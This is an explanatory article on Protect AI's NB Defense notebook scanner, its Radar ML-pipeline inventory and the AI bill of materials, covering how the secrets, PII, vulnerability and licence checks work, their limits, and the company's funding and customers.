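# Protect AI's NB Defense notebook scanner, Radar platform and AI bill of materials

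## Protect AI and the security gap it set out to fill

Protect AI was a Seattle company that sold security software for machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn their behaviour from data rather than follow rules written by a programmer. Its first product, NB Defense, came out in December 2022. It scans Jupyter notebooks, the interactive files in which data scientists do much of their early work. In July 2023 the company announced Radar, which inventories the systems that turn data into working models and produces what the company came to call an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM). Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security firm, bought Protect AI in July 2025.

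### Founders and launch

Ian Swanson, the chief executive, had already sold two start-ups, according to GeekWire's *Seattle cybersecurity startup that aims to protect machine learning-based code lands $13.5M*. American Express bought Sometrics, a virtual-currency business, in 2011, and Oracle bought DataScience.com, a cloud workspace for data scientists, in 2018. After working at Oracle, Swanson spent two years at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, running the teams that sold its AI services worldwide.

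His co-founders came from the same two companies. Daryan Dehghanpisheh had led the machine-learning solution architects at AWS, according to *Welcome, Protect AI!* (2023), a post by Salesforce Ventures, an investor in the company. Badar Ahmed had headed engineering at DataScience.com and later became a director of engineering at Oracle Cloud. His teams' products there included hosted notebooks, according to The Org's *Badar Ahmed*, and Protect AI's first product would inspect the same kind of tool.

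SiliconANGLE's *AI and machine learning cybersecurity startup Protect AI raises $35M* (2023) and Salesforce Ventures date Protect AI's founding to 2022, while a later GeekWire profile gives 2021. Both dates fit the account of an early investor, boldstart ventures. Its *From Inception to AI security leader* (2025) describes a conversation with Swanson in Hawaii about three and a half years before April 2025, when there was no slide deck or company name. The timeline in its *Protect AI* dates boldstart's first investment to 25 March 2022.

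The founders began with adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can fool a model with crafted inputs, but found little demand for it, according to GeekWire. When the company came out of stealth on 15 December 2022, it had 15 employees, $13.5 million from a seed round led by Acrew Capital and boldstart ventures, and one product, the free notebook scanner NB Defense. Swanson said in the launch announcement that notebooks were the logical place to start because nearly all machine-learning code begins there. Help Net Security's *Protect AI emerges from stealth and raises $13.5 million* carries the announcement largely in the company's own words. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity startup Protect AI launches with $13.5 million in funding* (2022) is more cautious, saying that NB Defense was "claimed to be" the industry's first product of its kind.

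### What a notebook file contains

On screen a Jupyter notebook looks like a lab diary: a paragraph of explanation, a few lines of code, the chart that the code drew, then more code. On disk it is a single text file in JSON, a common format for structured data. The top level, as Jupyter's *The Notebook file format* sets it out, consists of some metadata, two version numbers and a list of cells. Markdown cells hold formatted text. Code cells hold source code and, beside it, a list of the outputs from running it. (Raw cells, which hold text for conversion to other formats, matter little here.)

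A code cell might look like this, with an invented password:

```json
{
  "cell_type": "code",
  "execution_count": 3,
  "metadata": {},
  "source": "print(db_url)",
  "outputs": [
    {
      "output_type": "stream",
      "name": "stdout",
      "text": "postgres://admin:letmein@db.example.com/patients"
    }
  ]
}
```

The line of code is harmless, but its output contains the password, because the variable held it when the cell ran and Jupyter saved what the code printed. A colleague who reviews only the code will miss it. Jupyter also saves customer data when a cell displays the first rows of a customer table. When a cell fails, Jupyter stores the error's name, message and traceback, which is the chain of calls that led to the failure. King (2022) warned in *Announcing NB Defense* that these tracebacks can contain credentials or personally identifiable information (PII). Chris King was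 Protect AI's head of product and had come from AWS. He admitted that when he was in a hurry there, he might write an authentication token straight into a notebook.

### Pipelines and the AI supply chain

A notebook is usually the first stage of an ML pipeline, the series of automated steps that turns data and code into a trained and deployed model. Swanson described the stages in *The Five Pillars Of MLSecOps With Ian Swanson*, a Snyk podcast interview. Practitioners explore and clean the data and split it into sets for training, validation and testing. They choose which features of the data to give the model, adjust the training settings and evaluate the result. Then they save the model to a file, put it on a server and monitor it, and after a while they start again with newer data.

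Much of what passes through a pipeline comes from outside the team that runs it. For example, engineers at a bank that wants to sort complaint letters might download another company's pretrained language model and fine-tune it (train it a little further) on a few thousand old letters. They would use open-source packages, and probably outside tools for labelling data and storing model versions. An AI system's supply chain consists of the packages, pretrained models, datasets and tools it takes from elsewhere or from earlier stages. A fault in any of them can end up in the finished model.

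Attackers have exploited the package part of this chain for years. King cited more than 40,000 installs in 2021 of malicious packages from PyPI, the public repository for Python code. Protect AI (2025) told the White House science office about a North Korean group that planted poisoned packages there in 2024, and acknowledged that the attack did not specifically target AI models. Machine-learning teams share these risks with everyone else who writes Python. In the Snyk interview, Swanson described a risk particular to machine learning, a flaw in MLflow, which is a popular open-source tool for running pipelines and storing models. The US standards agency NIST scored the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity. Swanson said an attacker could use it to steal a company's models or to inject code and alter them.

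### From the software bill of materials to the AI-BOM

Software engineers already had a way to keep track of parts that other people made. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components and versions that make up a piece of software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the current guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, compares it to a list of ingredients. A bare one for the bank's complaint sorter, with name, version and producer, might read:

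```
transformers   4.40.0   Hugging Face
torch          2.3.0    PyTorch Team
numpy          1.26.4   NumPy Developers
```

A real SBOM has more fields, including the licence and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If someone discovers a vulnerability in torch 2.3.0, the bank can search its SBOMs to find every program that contains that version. CISA asks for SBOMs complete enough that the bank can also rule out a flaw when the affected component isn't listed.

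But those three lines would be just as accurate for a model that writes poetry. They do not identify the pretrained model, the letters or the settings of the training run. They also leave out the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. If someone slipped false examples into the letters, the SBOM would not change by a character. CISA's guidance allows for this, since an SBOM "may exclude non-code files", and datasets and weights are mostly that. (Mostly, because some formats for saving a model can carry code that runs when a program loads the file.)

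An AI-BOM is an inventory of the datasets, models, code and dependencies of an AI system. It keeps the lines of the SBOM and adds the ones that were missing. For the complaint sorter they might be:

```
base model      bert-base-uncased, Google, hash of the file
training data   complaint-letters-2022, internal, contains PII
fine-tuning     supervised, three passes over the data
weights         complaint-sorter v3, hash of the file
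```

Government agencies have since proposed much the same additions. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommends adding voluntary fields to the ordinary SBOM. For each model, developers would record a hash of its file or weights, the earlier model they derived it from and the training methods they used. For each dataset, they would record where the data came from, how it was collected and labelled, and whether it includes PII.

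Protect AI's marketing was more critical of SBOMs than the agencies are. The company wrote in *Revolutionizing AI Security with an AI Bill of Materials (AI-BOM)* that tools like the SBOM "fail to address the unique complexities of AI ecosystems". CISA's position is that AI is software, so the ordinary SBOM elements already cover many of its components, though some further data about models and datasets may be useful.

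When Protect AI announced Radar in July 2023, it called the inventory an MLBOM, as SecurityWeek's *Protect AI Raises $35 Million to Protect Machine Learning and AI Assets* reported. Swanson said in the Snyk interview that the organisations behind the main SBOM formats were calling the same thing an "AI BOM", and his company later adopted that name. Its blog post credits Dehghanpisheh with introducing the AI-BOM in a talk at the RSA Conference, a large security trade event, though Swanson's remark casts doubt on that credit. The US Army was also using the term by early 2024, when it asked industry about building such tools, and Trail of Bits replied with *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024). Protect AI's product page for Radar, *End-to-End AI Risk Management*, still offers a "Downloadable MLBOM".

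### The company's case, and "MLSecOps"

Protect AI's sales pitch was that companies' existing security tools missed both notebooks and pipelines. The people who vouched for this claim in the launch announcement were the company's staff, an investor and an adviser.

King wrote that existing code scanners, both open-source and commercial, "do not work on Jupyter Notebooks" because they cannot parse a file that mixes code, markup and shell commands. This is partly true, since a static analyser, which looks for flaws in source code without running it, is built to read Python files, and notebooks are stored as JSON. But the format is public and a short script can extract the code cells, and a tool that simply searches text for strings that look like passwords can read a notebook as it is. The launch announcement's description of NB Defense as a "translation layer" from traditional security capabilities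 is fair, and more modest than King's claim.

The gap probably came more from habit than from a lack of technique. Dan Plastina, a former head of security services at AWS who advised Protect AI, said in the announcement that enterprises did not commonly scan their machine-learning code at all. The company reported that it had run NB Defense on more than 1,000 public notebooks and found "many examples" of exposed secrets, leaked PII and critical vulnerabilities. The announcement gave no counts of these problems, so readers cannot judge how common they were.

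Swanson said of the pipeline that security reviewers often receive only the finished model, perhaps just the file that will go into production, when the choices that could have compromised it were made several steps earlier. He told Snyk about a healthcare organisation where an insider stole patient data while building models. Nobody had recorded who built which model from what, so the organisation could not reconstruct what the insider had done. Swanson did not name the organisation, so outsiders cannot check the story, and good access logs on the data might have helped as much as an inventory of models. Asked what existing supply-chain tools lacked, he said the main thing was visibility, and acknowledged that tools like Snyk's might well run the tests once a bill of materials showed what a pipeline contained.

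The company called its remedy MLSecOps, short for machine learning security operations. The word imitates DevSecOps, the practice of building security checks into everyday software development instead of leaving them to the end, and Swanson defined it as the same idea for developing and deploying machine learning. He divided it into five "pillars":

- supply chain vulnerabilities
- model provenance, meaning a record of who built a model, from what and how
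- governance, risk and compliance
- trusted AI, which covers fairness, ethics and bias
- adversarial machine learning

A bill of materials directly serves the first two, and Swanson treated the third as dependent on them. His company had failed to find customers in the last field, which he described as "a little bit more future state".

Swanson argued that machine learning needed a discipline of its own because a model is dynamic and "constantly learning". Most deployed models keep the same weights until someone retrains them, so this is an overstatement. It is more defensible to say that retraining on new data can change what a system does without anyone editing the code, so the code's history doesn't record every change to the system.

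The company also hoped to own MLSecOps as a market category, but at first there was little demand. Swanson told GeekWire in 2022 that convincing security executives would be a challenge, and Plastina conceded that the subject was not yet a priority for most of them. OpenAI had released ChatGPT shortly before the company's launch, and it changed what boards were asking about. In July 2023, Salesforce Ventures wrote in the post announcing its own investment in the company that machine-learning security had become a top-three budget priority for chief information security officers "in recent months".

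### Main events, 2022 to 2025

- **25 March 2022:** boldstart ventures makes its first investment.
- **15 December 2022:** Protect AI announces itself with $13.5 million in seed funding and releases NB Defense free of charge.
- **26 July 2023:** The company announces Radar, at first under the name AI Radar, and a $35 million funding round.
- **5 October 2023:** Protect AI (2023) offers NB Defense under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, together with ModelScan, which checks model files, and Rebuff, which checks the prompts that users send to language models.
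- **2024:** A further funding round values the company at $460 million, by boldstart ventures' account.
- **28 April 2025:** Palo Alto Networks announces that it will buy Protect AI.
- **July 2025:** Palo Alto Networks completes the purchase.

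## How NB Defense scans a notebook

NB Defense comes as a command-line tool, which scans whole folders of notebooks, and an extension to JupyterLab, the browser workspace where many people write notebooks, which scans the open notebook. Protect AI's *Getting Started* guide recommends the extension for people fixing their own notebooks, and the command line for scanning large collections or automatically checking notebooks before they enter a shared repository. Both programs look for secrets (passwords, keys and tokens), PII, packages with known vulnerabilities, and packages whose licences a company might not want. At launch, the extension looked only for secrets and PII, according to King. Protect AI added the two package checks later.

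### From file to report

A command-line scan starts with one line, typed in the project's folder:

```
nbdefense scan -r
```

The `-r` flag extends the search to nested folders. NB Defense finds every notebook file and checks the code in the cells and the output saved with it, without running the code. On its first run, it prompts the user for permission to install extra tools, including a language model that recognises PII. The model runs on the user's machine, so the PII check doesn't send the notebook's contents anywhere.

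The scan produces a web page that groups the problems by category. For a secret or a piece of PII, it gives the file name, the cell number and the input or output that contains it. In the earlier example of a cell that printed a database address, the report should point to the output rather than the harmless line of code. The program can also write the report as JSON for other software to read. Protect AI's *CLI Flags* page lists a few other options, including one that answers yes to every prompt so that a scan can run unattended. The extension shows its findings in a side panel. According to Protect AI's *JupyterLab Extension* guide, clicking on a finding opens the cell, which has a red background and the offending characters underlined.

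A report that listed passwords in full would itself be a leak, so NB Defense masks them. Protect AI's *Scan Settings* page gives three ways of doing it:

| Setting | What the report shows |
|---|---|
| PARTIAL (the default) | `4aed****78$` |
| ALL | `*****` |
| HASH | `h3hb54i109k` |

HASH replaces the secret with a fingerprint computed from it, which should let a reviewer spot the same password in two notebooks without seeing it. This protects weak passwords poorly, because an attacker can fingerprint a few million common passwords and look for a match. King advised users not to commit the reports to their repositories at all, because they record past problems.

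The best time to scan a notebook is before it enters version control. Git, the usual system, keeps old versions, so a password deleted from the current copy remains in earlier ones. NB Defense can run as a pre-commit hook, a check that Git runs before it records a change. Teams can also run it later on a server, and Help Net Security mentions GitHub's automation service as one way to schedule these scans. When a scan finds a secret, King advises editing it out and scanning again. If anyone else has seen the notebook, the owner also needs to change the password.

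### Secrets and the entropy rule

The secrets check is a wrapper around detect-secrets, Yelp's open-source scanner. Protect AI's *Secrets Detection* page lists 22 detectors. Most of them look for the format of one service's keys, such as Slack's or Stripe's. The basic-authentication detector looks for a username and password inside a web address, so it should catch the `admin:letmein@` in the earlier example. Another detector looks for words such as "password" near a value. The last two measure Shannon entropy to find strings that seem random.

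Entropy here measures how evenly a string spreads itself over different characters. If character *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the string, the entropy in bits per character is:

```
H = − Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ
```

A string that repeats one letter scores 0, while a string of *n* different characters scores log₂ *n*, the maximum for its length. By default, NB Defense flags strings that look like Base64, which encodes data using 64 letters, digits and symbols, if they score above 4.5 bits. The limit is 3.0 bits for hexadecimal strings, which use only 16 characters.

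Short keys can't exceed the 4.5 limit. A string with *k* different characters can score at most log₂ *k*. Since log₂ 22 is about 4.46 and log₂ 23 is about 4.52, a string needs at least 23 different characters to exceed the limit. A 20-character key can score at most log₂ 20, or about 4.32, however random it is.

Amazon's access key IDs are 20 characters long. In the dummy one that Amazon prints in its documentation, `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`, the letter A appears three times, four letters appear twice and nine characters appear once:

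```
A, three times:          0.15 × log₂(1/0.15)    = 0.41
I, O, N, E, twice each:  4 × 0.10 × log₂(10)    = 1.33
nine others, once each:  9 × 0.05 × log₂(20)    = 1.94

H    = 3.68
```

The entropy rule would ignore this key, so NB Defense has to rely on its detector for Amazon keys, which looks for a known prefix such as AKIA followed by 16 capital letters and digits. The entropy rule detects longer secrets more easily. It usually catches a random 40-character Base64 string, for example, because such a string averages about 4.8 bits of entropy per character.

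The hexadecimal limit is much looser. A string needs at least nine different characters to exceed 3.0 bits, and nearly any random string of 32 hexadecimal characters does. Many harmless strings, such as file checksums and Git commit identifiers, also exceed the limit. Users can raise either limit as far as 8.0, but a Base64 string can't score much above 6 and a hexadecimal string can't score above 4, so a limit in the upper part of that range turns the rule off.

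The default configuration on Protect AI's *CLI Settings* page has no detector for OpenAI, Anthropic or Hugging Face (the main site for sharing models) keys, which machine-learning teams are especially likely to paste into notebooks. NB Defense can still find such a key through its keyword or entropy rule, depending on how the line is written and how long the key is.

### Personal data

To detect personally identifiable information (PII), Protect AI adapted Presidio, Microsoft's open-source library for finding personal data in text. The check covers 20 types of information, according to Protect AI's *Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* page. Some, such as email addresses and social security numbers, have a recognisable format, but names don't, so the check needs a language model from spaCy, an open-source text-processing library, to find them. If the user hasn't installed the model,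 the PII check returns an error.

Each possible match gets a confidence score between 0 and 1, and by default NB Defense reports those that score at least 0.8. Users can change the threshold for all types at once or for each type separately. Lowering it finds more matches but also raises more false alarms.

The 20 types of PII that NB Defense looks for include place names and mentions of a nationality, religion or political affiliation. It rates every PII finding as high severity, so a notebook about rainfall in Ohio could produce a list of high-severity privacy warnings. The sample in Protect AI's documentation has 40 possible pieces of PII in a single cell. A reviewer who gets many reports like that will probably stop reading them, unless someone first switches off the noisier types.

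The check also works only in English, and its country-specific identifiers come from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, so it would be of little use to a German hospital.

The secrets and PII checks also can read output only if it is saved in the file. Protect AI tells users to run all the code before they scan. If a data scientist clears the output first, NB Defense won't find a customer table that the code would print. That is the right behaviour for deciding whether the file is safe to email, because the table isn't in it. But a colleague with access to the same database can restore the table by running the notebook and saving it.

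### Packages and licences

A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. NB Defense finds CVEs by passing package names and versions to Trivy, an open-source scanner from the security company Aqua. Protect AI's *CVE Detection* page explains that the two programs get those names in different ways.

The command line reads `requirements.txt`, the file in which Python projects usually list the packages they need. It checks only pinned dependencies, meaning packages listed with one exact version:

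```
numpy==1.0.0     checked
numpy>=1.0.0     skipped
```

The second line could install any of dozens of versions, so there is no single version to look up. Many notebook projects have dependency lists without exact versions, or no list, so the command line's CVE check does little for them.

The extension collects the modules that the notebook's code imports, matches them to packages in the notebook's kernel (the process that runs the code) and checks the installed versions. This is the better method because it covers what is on the machine. Data scientists often install a package with a command inside a cell, and the extension can check that package, while the command line will miss it unless someone also adds it to the list. But according to Protect AI's description, the extension doesn't check the other packages that an imported package depends on unless the notebook imports those too.

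The licence check finds packages in the same two ways and compares each one's licence with a list of accepted names. Protect AI's *License Detection* page doesn't describe an outside scanner for this check. The default list has 15 names, including four spellings of "Apache" and four of "BSD", presumably because package authors aren't consistent. An accepted licence spelled another way would probably raise a false alarm. The command line's licence report also lists unpinned packages, which is useful because the CVE check skips them.

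King's example of a bad licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which he called "not viable for your work". That is too strong as a general rule. The GPL allows commercial use, and its main requirement, to share source code on the same terms, applies to people who distribute the software. A bank that runs a model only on its own servers may have no problem with the licence.

King's post also gave fake and poisoned packages on PyPI as a reason to scan notebooks, but the CVE check is poorly suited to catching them. A CVE normally describes an unintended flaw in legitimate software. If someone writes a package to steal passwords and uploads it under a name one letter away from a popular one, PyPI's administrators delete it when they find out, and it usually gets no CVE. A hijacked release of a genuine package sometimes gets one, after the damage is done. In *Mitigating supply chain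 attacks through detection of high risk software dependencies*, Vojnovic found the same gap at the Dutch bank Rabobank, whose scanner, Nexus IQ, identified only vulnerable packages. The bank would have needed additional products to protect itself from malicious ones.

The extension also checks packages too late. It can check only those already in the kernel, and Protect AI suggests running the notebook first to make sure they are there. King himself pointed out that a malicious package may already have done harm once someone installs and imports it.

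### Other scanners

King's claim that existing scanners "do not work" on notebooks looks weaker given that NB Defense uses detect-secrets, Presidio and Trivy, which all existed already. On the command line, two of its four checks read `requirements.txt` instead of the notebook, and Trivy can scan that file without NB Defense.

Protect AI's *Update FAQ*, a proposed change to the documentation on GitHub, contained the line that most security tools "do not support" notebook files. A reviewer seems to have noticed the overstatement and suggested saying instead that those tools don't present their findings in a way a Jupyter user understands, because they report a line of a JSON file and not a cell. This is a much better description of what NB Defense added. A data scientist who has only seen the notebook on screen needs a location like "the output of cell 14" rather than "line 2,318".

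Other companies have made tools for related problems. NVIDIA's *Evaluating the Security of Jupyter Environments* introduced jupysec, an extension that uses almost 100 rules to check a Jupyter installation for risky settings and signs of a break-in. Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI's new owner, has a pre-commit scanner, but its *Pre-commit hook usage* page says the scanner checks only for secrets, and only in the changes someone is about to commit.

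The closest later product is Google's Notebook Security Scanner, which checks notebooks in Colab Enterprise, Google's hosted notebook service for companies. Google Cloud's *Enable and use Notebook Security Scanner* guide describes only a check for vulnerable Python packages, so the scanner doesn't help with leaked passwords or patient records. It is available in four Google Cloud regions, and only to customers on the Premium or Enterprise tier of Security Command Center, Google's security product. Google will close the Enterprise tier on 21 May 2027 and move those customers to Premium, according to Google Cloud's *Security Command Center release notes*.

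One large advantage of Google's scanner is that an administrator turns it on once for a whole organisation, and it then scans every notebook in those regions daily. With NB Defense, each data scientist has to remember to press the button or install the hook, unless the team has set up a scan on its server.

### Releases and use

NB Defense was free from the start, but in December 2022 users had to sign up, wait for Protect AI to email licence keys and install the software from a private server. Protect AI's *PAI Updates* page lists a post announcing a public beta on 27 February 2023. When Protect AI announced the Apache 2.0 licence that October, Dark Reading's *Protect AI Releases 3 AI/ML Security Tools as Open Source* (2023) treated the licence as new.

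The public release came earlier than that. In spring 2024, the *nbdefense* page on Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source packages, listed the latest version as about a year old, and the first version was older. Anyone could therefore install NB Defense from PyPI by roughly spring 2023, and Protect AI's *NB Defense* page for version 1.0.2 gives an ordinary install command with no key. Protect AI applied the Apache licence by October 2023, possibly months earlier.

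As of August 2026, the newest version of NB Defense was 1.0.5, the last of six. The text of its PyPI page doesn't show an upload date, but it does show that Protect AI packaged the release with Poetry 1.8.0, which came out in February 2024. Version 1.0.5 must therefore be newer than the year-old release that Ecosyste.ms listed in spring 2024.

Few people appear to use it:

| Date | Downloads from PyPI | GitHub stars | GitHub forks |
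|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 118 in a month | 45 | 7 |
| March 2026 | – | 86 | 22 |
| September 2026 | 59 in a week | – | – |

The 2024 figures come from Ecosyste.ms, the March 2026 ones from Protect AI's GitHub page, and the last from the *nbdefense* page of Socket, a company that monitors packages for security problems. A star is only a bookmark, and a fork is a copy of the code. For comparison, in March 2026 Protect AI's free tool ModelScan had 660 stars, and its free tool LLM Guard, which screens traffic to and from language models, had about 2,700.

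Download counts can overstate or understate use. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes how mirrors, security scanners and analysis bots inflate them on npm, the JavaScript equivalent of PyPI. NB Defense has 59 downloads a week, so automated downloads could account for much of the total. But a company that keeps its own copy of the package may install it a thousand times and add one download to the count. The early installs with licence keys aren't counted, because they came from a different server. Even so, a large number of uncounted users would probably have left some trace. The OECD's *NB Defense* entry, in a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, has a space for users to describe how they have used it and shows no replies.

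Development has more or less stopped. The main repository was last updated on 6 February 2025, before the sale to Palo Alto Networks. In March 2026 the repository wasn't marked as archived, GitHub's label for a project that accepts no more changes. LLM Guard did get that label on 9 July 2026, Ben reported in *LLM Guard Is Archived* on the blog of the software vendor Grepture. NB Defense is also partly unfinished. King said at launch that it was vital for the tool to work on every cloud platform, but Protect AI's *SageMaker Studio* page, for one of Amazon's main notebook services, contains only the words "Coming Soon".

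The JupyterLab extension is in a worse state than the command-line program. Protect AI's *NB Defense Jupyter Lab Extension* repository has 17 commits, and according to the documentation, the extension works only with JupyterLab 3. JupyterLab 4 came out in May 2023, so anyone with an up-to-date installation has to use the command line.

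## How Radar records an ML pipeline

NB Defense scans the current version of a notebook. Protect AI designed Radar to keep a history of the rest of the pipeline. Each time a company trained a model, Radar would save an AI-BOM for that run, and the company could search the saved versions later.

### One record per run

Swanson described the mechanism in July 2023 in VentureBeat's *Protect AI raises $35M to expand its AI and machine learning security*. It has four steps:

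1. Engineers add Radar's code to the pipeline, or to the system that automatically tests and releases their software.
2. Each time the pipeline runs, this code collects metadata, meaning facts about the run such as names, versions and settings.
3. Radar saves the metadata as a new, time-stamped version of the AI-BOM.
4. Users search the versions and set policies for Radar to check them against.

By Swanson's account, a record could include:

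- the data that engineers used to train, validate and test the model
- how they tuned it
- its features, the properties it bases predictions on, such as the size of a payment
- the file format of the finished model
- the open-source components behind it

Metadata identifies a dataset but doesn't include its contents. This keeps the records small, but if someone adds false rows to a table without renaming it, the next record could look the same as the last. A hash of the data would reveal the change, though not whether it was malicious. Protect AI hasn't said whether Radar recorded one, so it's hard to judge Swanson's claim that customers could use the AI-BOM to assess model poisoning, which means corrupting a model through its training data.

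Swanson also spoke of "real-time querying". The search may have been instant, but the records dated from the last pipeline run. If a bank retrains a model once a month, its newest record can be four weeks old.

### An illustration: three runs of a fraud model

This example is an illustration. The package, rowloader, is invented, and so is the layout of the records, because Protect AI hasn't published a real one. A bank trains a model to spot fraudulent card payments and retrains it each month:

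| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 March | 6 April | 4 May |
| Training data | payments-february | payments-march | payments-april |
| Starting model | none | none | fraud-v2 |
| rowloader version | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Model produced | fraud-v1 | fraud-v2 | fraud-v3 |

In August, a researcher discovers a flaw in rowloader 2.1 that lets a specially made data file run code on the machine that opens it. An attacker could have used the flaw to tamper with a model during training. The bank moved to version 2.2 in May, so a check of its current packages finds nothing wrong. To find out which models are affected, it has to search the old records. In SQL, the usual language for database searches, the query might be:

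```sql
SELECT model FROM runs
WHERE package = 'rowloader' AND version = '2.1';

-- result: fraud-v2
```

Run 3 used the fixed package, but it continued training from fraud-v2 and may have inherited the damage. The bank therefore needs a second query:

```sql
SELECT model FROM runs
WHERE starting_model = 'fraud-v2';

-- result: fraud-v3
```

The bank now knows to investigate fraud-v2 and fraud-v3. A bare SBOM for fraud-v3 would list rowloader 2.2 and wouldn't reveal the problem. The records can't show whether anyone exploited the flaw, so the bank would have to look through the training machine's logs or retrain both models.

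If an analyst at the bank had also trained a model with rowloader 2.1, but on a laptop and in a notebook without Radar's code, the first query would still return only fraud-v2, and the result wouldn't show that a model was missing. Adding Radar's code late causes a similar problem. If the engineers had added it in mid-April, Radar would have no record of run 2, so the first query would return nothing and nobody would have a reason to run the second.

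This is a serious weakness in a product marketed for visibility, because a team that skips other security steps will probably skip this one too. The insider in Swanson's healthcare story could have avoided Radar by building models outside the recorded pipeline. Radar may have had some way to find models on its own. In its launch release, Protect AI promised a view of a company's machine-learning tools, services and cloud infrastructure, and its product page lists a feature called "Exploration and Identification". Neither document explains how Radar would find a model whose pipeline didn't contain Radar's code.

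### The tools around the record

Many large companies use several machine-learning platforms at once. Swanson's examples were Amazon SageMaker, Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning and Dataiku. Radar was supposed to combine their records in one view, so that a single query would cover models trained on both Amazon's and Microsoft's services. This is probably the best argument for buying an inventory from an independent company, since Amazon has little reason to keep a good list of models on Azure.

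Engineers connected their pipelines to Radar by calling its SDK (software development kit) from their own code. The SDK, a Python package called `airadar`, is the only technical part of Radar that Protect AI made public. The source file for version 0.10.0 is only 31.6 kB, and the PyPI page has a one-line description of the package as an "SDK client". A client that small probably collects the metadata and sends it to a server, where the rest of Radar runs.

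The policy engine compares the recorded facts with the customer's rules. The bank could ban rowloader 2.1, for example, or forbid any training data that contains PII. The second rule works only if a person or a scanner has marked which datasets contain PII. Protect AI wrote in 2024 that Radar could enforce policies across all platforms "with a single call". That suggests a pipeline could call Radar and stop if the model failed the check, but the company gave no example of a rule or of a pipeline that used one. According to the launch release, the AI-BOM also recorded policy violations, along with what had changed, when, and who had changed it.

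Radar also scanned models for malicious code. By May 2024, Protect AI had a separate product for this, Guardian, which it described as a gateway that checks models before they enter a company's systems (Protect AI, 2024). Radar's product page lists model scanning too, so the two products may have shared a scanner.

Users could download the AI-BOM, and Swanson told VentureBeat that they could deliver it to "stakeholders". A bank might give it to an auditor, for instance.

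In May 2024, Protect AI launched Sightline, a database of vulnerabilities in AI and machine-learning software. Much of its material comes from huntr, a programme in which Protect AI pays outside researchers to find vulnerabilities. Protect AI said huntr had more than 15,000 members, who found over 50 vulnerabilities a month. Anyone could browse the published entries. Paying customers also saw undisclosed vulnerabilities, on average 30 days before they appeared in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue.

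Linking the two products makes sense. In the example, Sightline would report the flaw in rowloader 2.1, and Radar would identify which of the bank's models it affected. Without Radar, the bank's engineers would have to check dozens of alerts a month by hand to see which ones mattered.

The 30-day figure is harder to interpret. It comes from Protect AI and measures the time until a government catalogue lists the flaw, which may be well after the software's developers announced it. An early warning can also arrive before there is a fix, and a customer may then have to isolate the affected system or turn it off.

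### What the public record leaves out

Protect AI published detailed documentation for NB Defense, including the default entropy limits. The public record on Radar contains no manual, sample AI-BOM or independent test. Nearly all of it is the company's marketing, and VentureBeat's article consists mostly of Swanson's answers.

The product page doesn't give the file format of the downloaded AI-BOM. Other security tools could read an open format such as CycloneDX, but a PDF or a format specific to Radar would be useful mainly to people.

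Another is the meaning of "immutable", the launch release's word for the records. The product page calls them a "tamper-proof ledger". There are at least two things this could mean:

- **No edit button.** Users can add records but can't change them. This stops an engineer from quietly rewriting the entry for run 2, but someone with direct access to the database may still be able to.
- **A chain of hashes.** Each record includes a hash of the one before it. If someone alters run 2, its hash no longer matches the one stored in run 3, and the change shows. A person who controls the whole database can recalculate every later hash, so the chain is reliable only if someone else keeps a copy of a recent one.

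Protect AI's descriptions fit either design. Both designs would protect a record only after Radar had saved it, so if an attacker controlled the pipeline and made it report rowloader 2.2 when it had used 2.1, Radar would preserve a false record.

The closest thing to an outside assessment is a 2024 award from Cyber Defense Magazine, which named Protect AI its "Cutting Edge" MLSecOps solution. According to the announcement, certified security professionals selected the winners, but it doesn't mention any tests, and the award was for the company's whole platform.

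### Customers, partners and investors

In July 2023, Protect AI said Radar had "early customers" in financial services, healthcare and life sciences, and among suppliers of foundation models and machine-learning platforms. It didn't say how many there were or whether they were paying, and no announcement names a company that used Radar.

Protect AI made a broader but less specific claim when it announced another funding round in August 2024. The announcement quoted Richard Seewald, who said that "national security organizations and Fortune 500 customers" trusted the company. Seewald ran Evolution Equity Partners, which led the round, and had joined Protect AI's board the year before. He was describing the whole platform, which had five products by then, so his claim could include Fortune 500 companies that had bought only Guardian.

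The businesses that praised Protect AI by name were mostly partners, which had their own reasons to promote it:

| Organisation | Date | Relationship | What it said |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGroup | July 2023 | Helps other companies adopt AI | Was "excited to see" Protect AI develop the platform |
| Pathfynder | May 2024 | Channel partner | Used Sightline for security tests |
| World Wide Technology | August 2024 | Partner that serves other companies | Praised the range of products |
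| Leidos | July 2025 | "Strategic partner" and early adopter | Praised model scanning, automated attack tests and runtime protection |

Leidos, a large US government contractor, comes closest to being a named user of Radar. A Leidos executive called Leidos "one of the early adopters of Protect AI" in the press release announcing that Palo Alto Networks (2025) had completed its purchase of Protect AI. The executive didn't mention Radar or an AI-BOM, and mainly praised functions of Protect AI's other products.

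AWS Marketplace's *Protect AI The Platform for AI and ML Security* also shows little sign of customers, as it has no reviews. This is weak evidence about sales, though, because large customers usually negotiate such contracts privately. The page offers Radar, described as "AI BOM", for $1 a year. The price must be a placeholder, because the other three products on the page also cost $1.

The investors are easier to identify. Evolution Equity Partners led both of the later funding rounds:

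| Round | Date | Amount | Total raised | New investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | July 2023 | $35 million | $48.5 million | Evolution Equity Partners, Salesforce Ventures |
| Series B | August 2024 | $60 million | $108.5 million | 01 Advisors, StepStone Group, Samsung |

GeekWire, citing Bloomberg, put the company's value at $400 million at the time of the second round. Nothing in the announcements suggests that Samsung or Salesforce used Radar, though both are large companies that might want an inventory of their own models.

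### From flagship to one product of five

In July 2023, Protect AI called AI Radar its "flagship product". By December it had shortened the name to Radar and still described itself mainly by that product.

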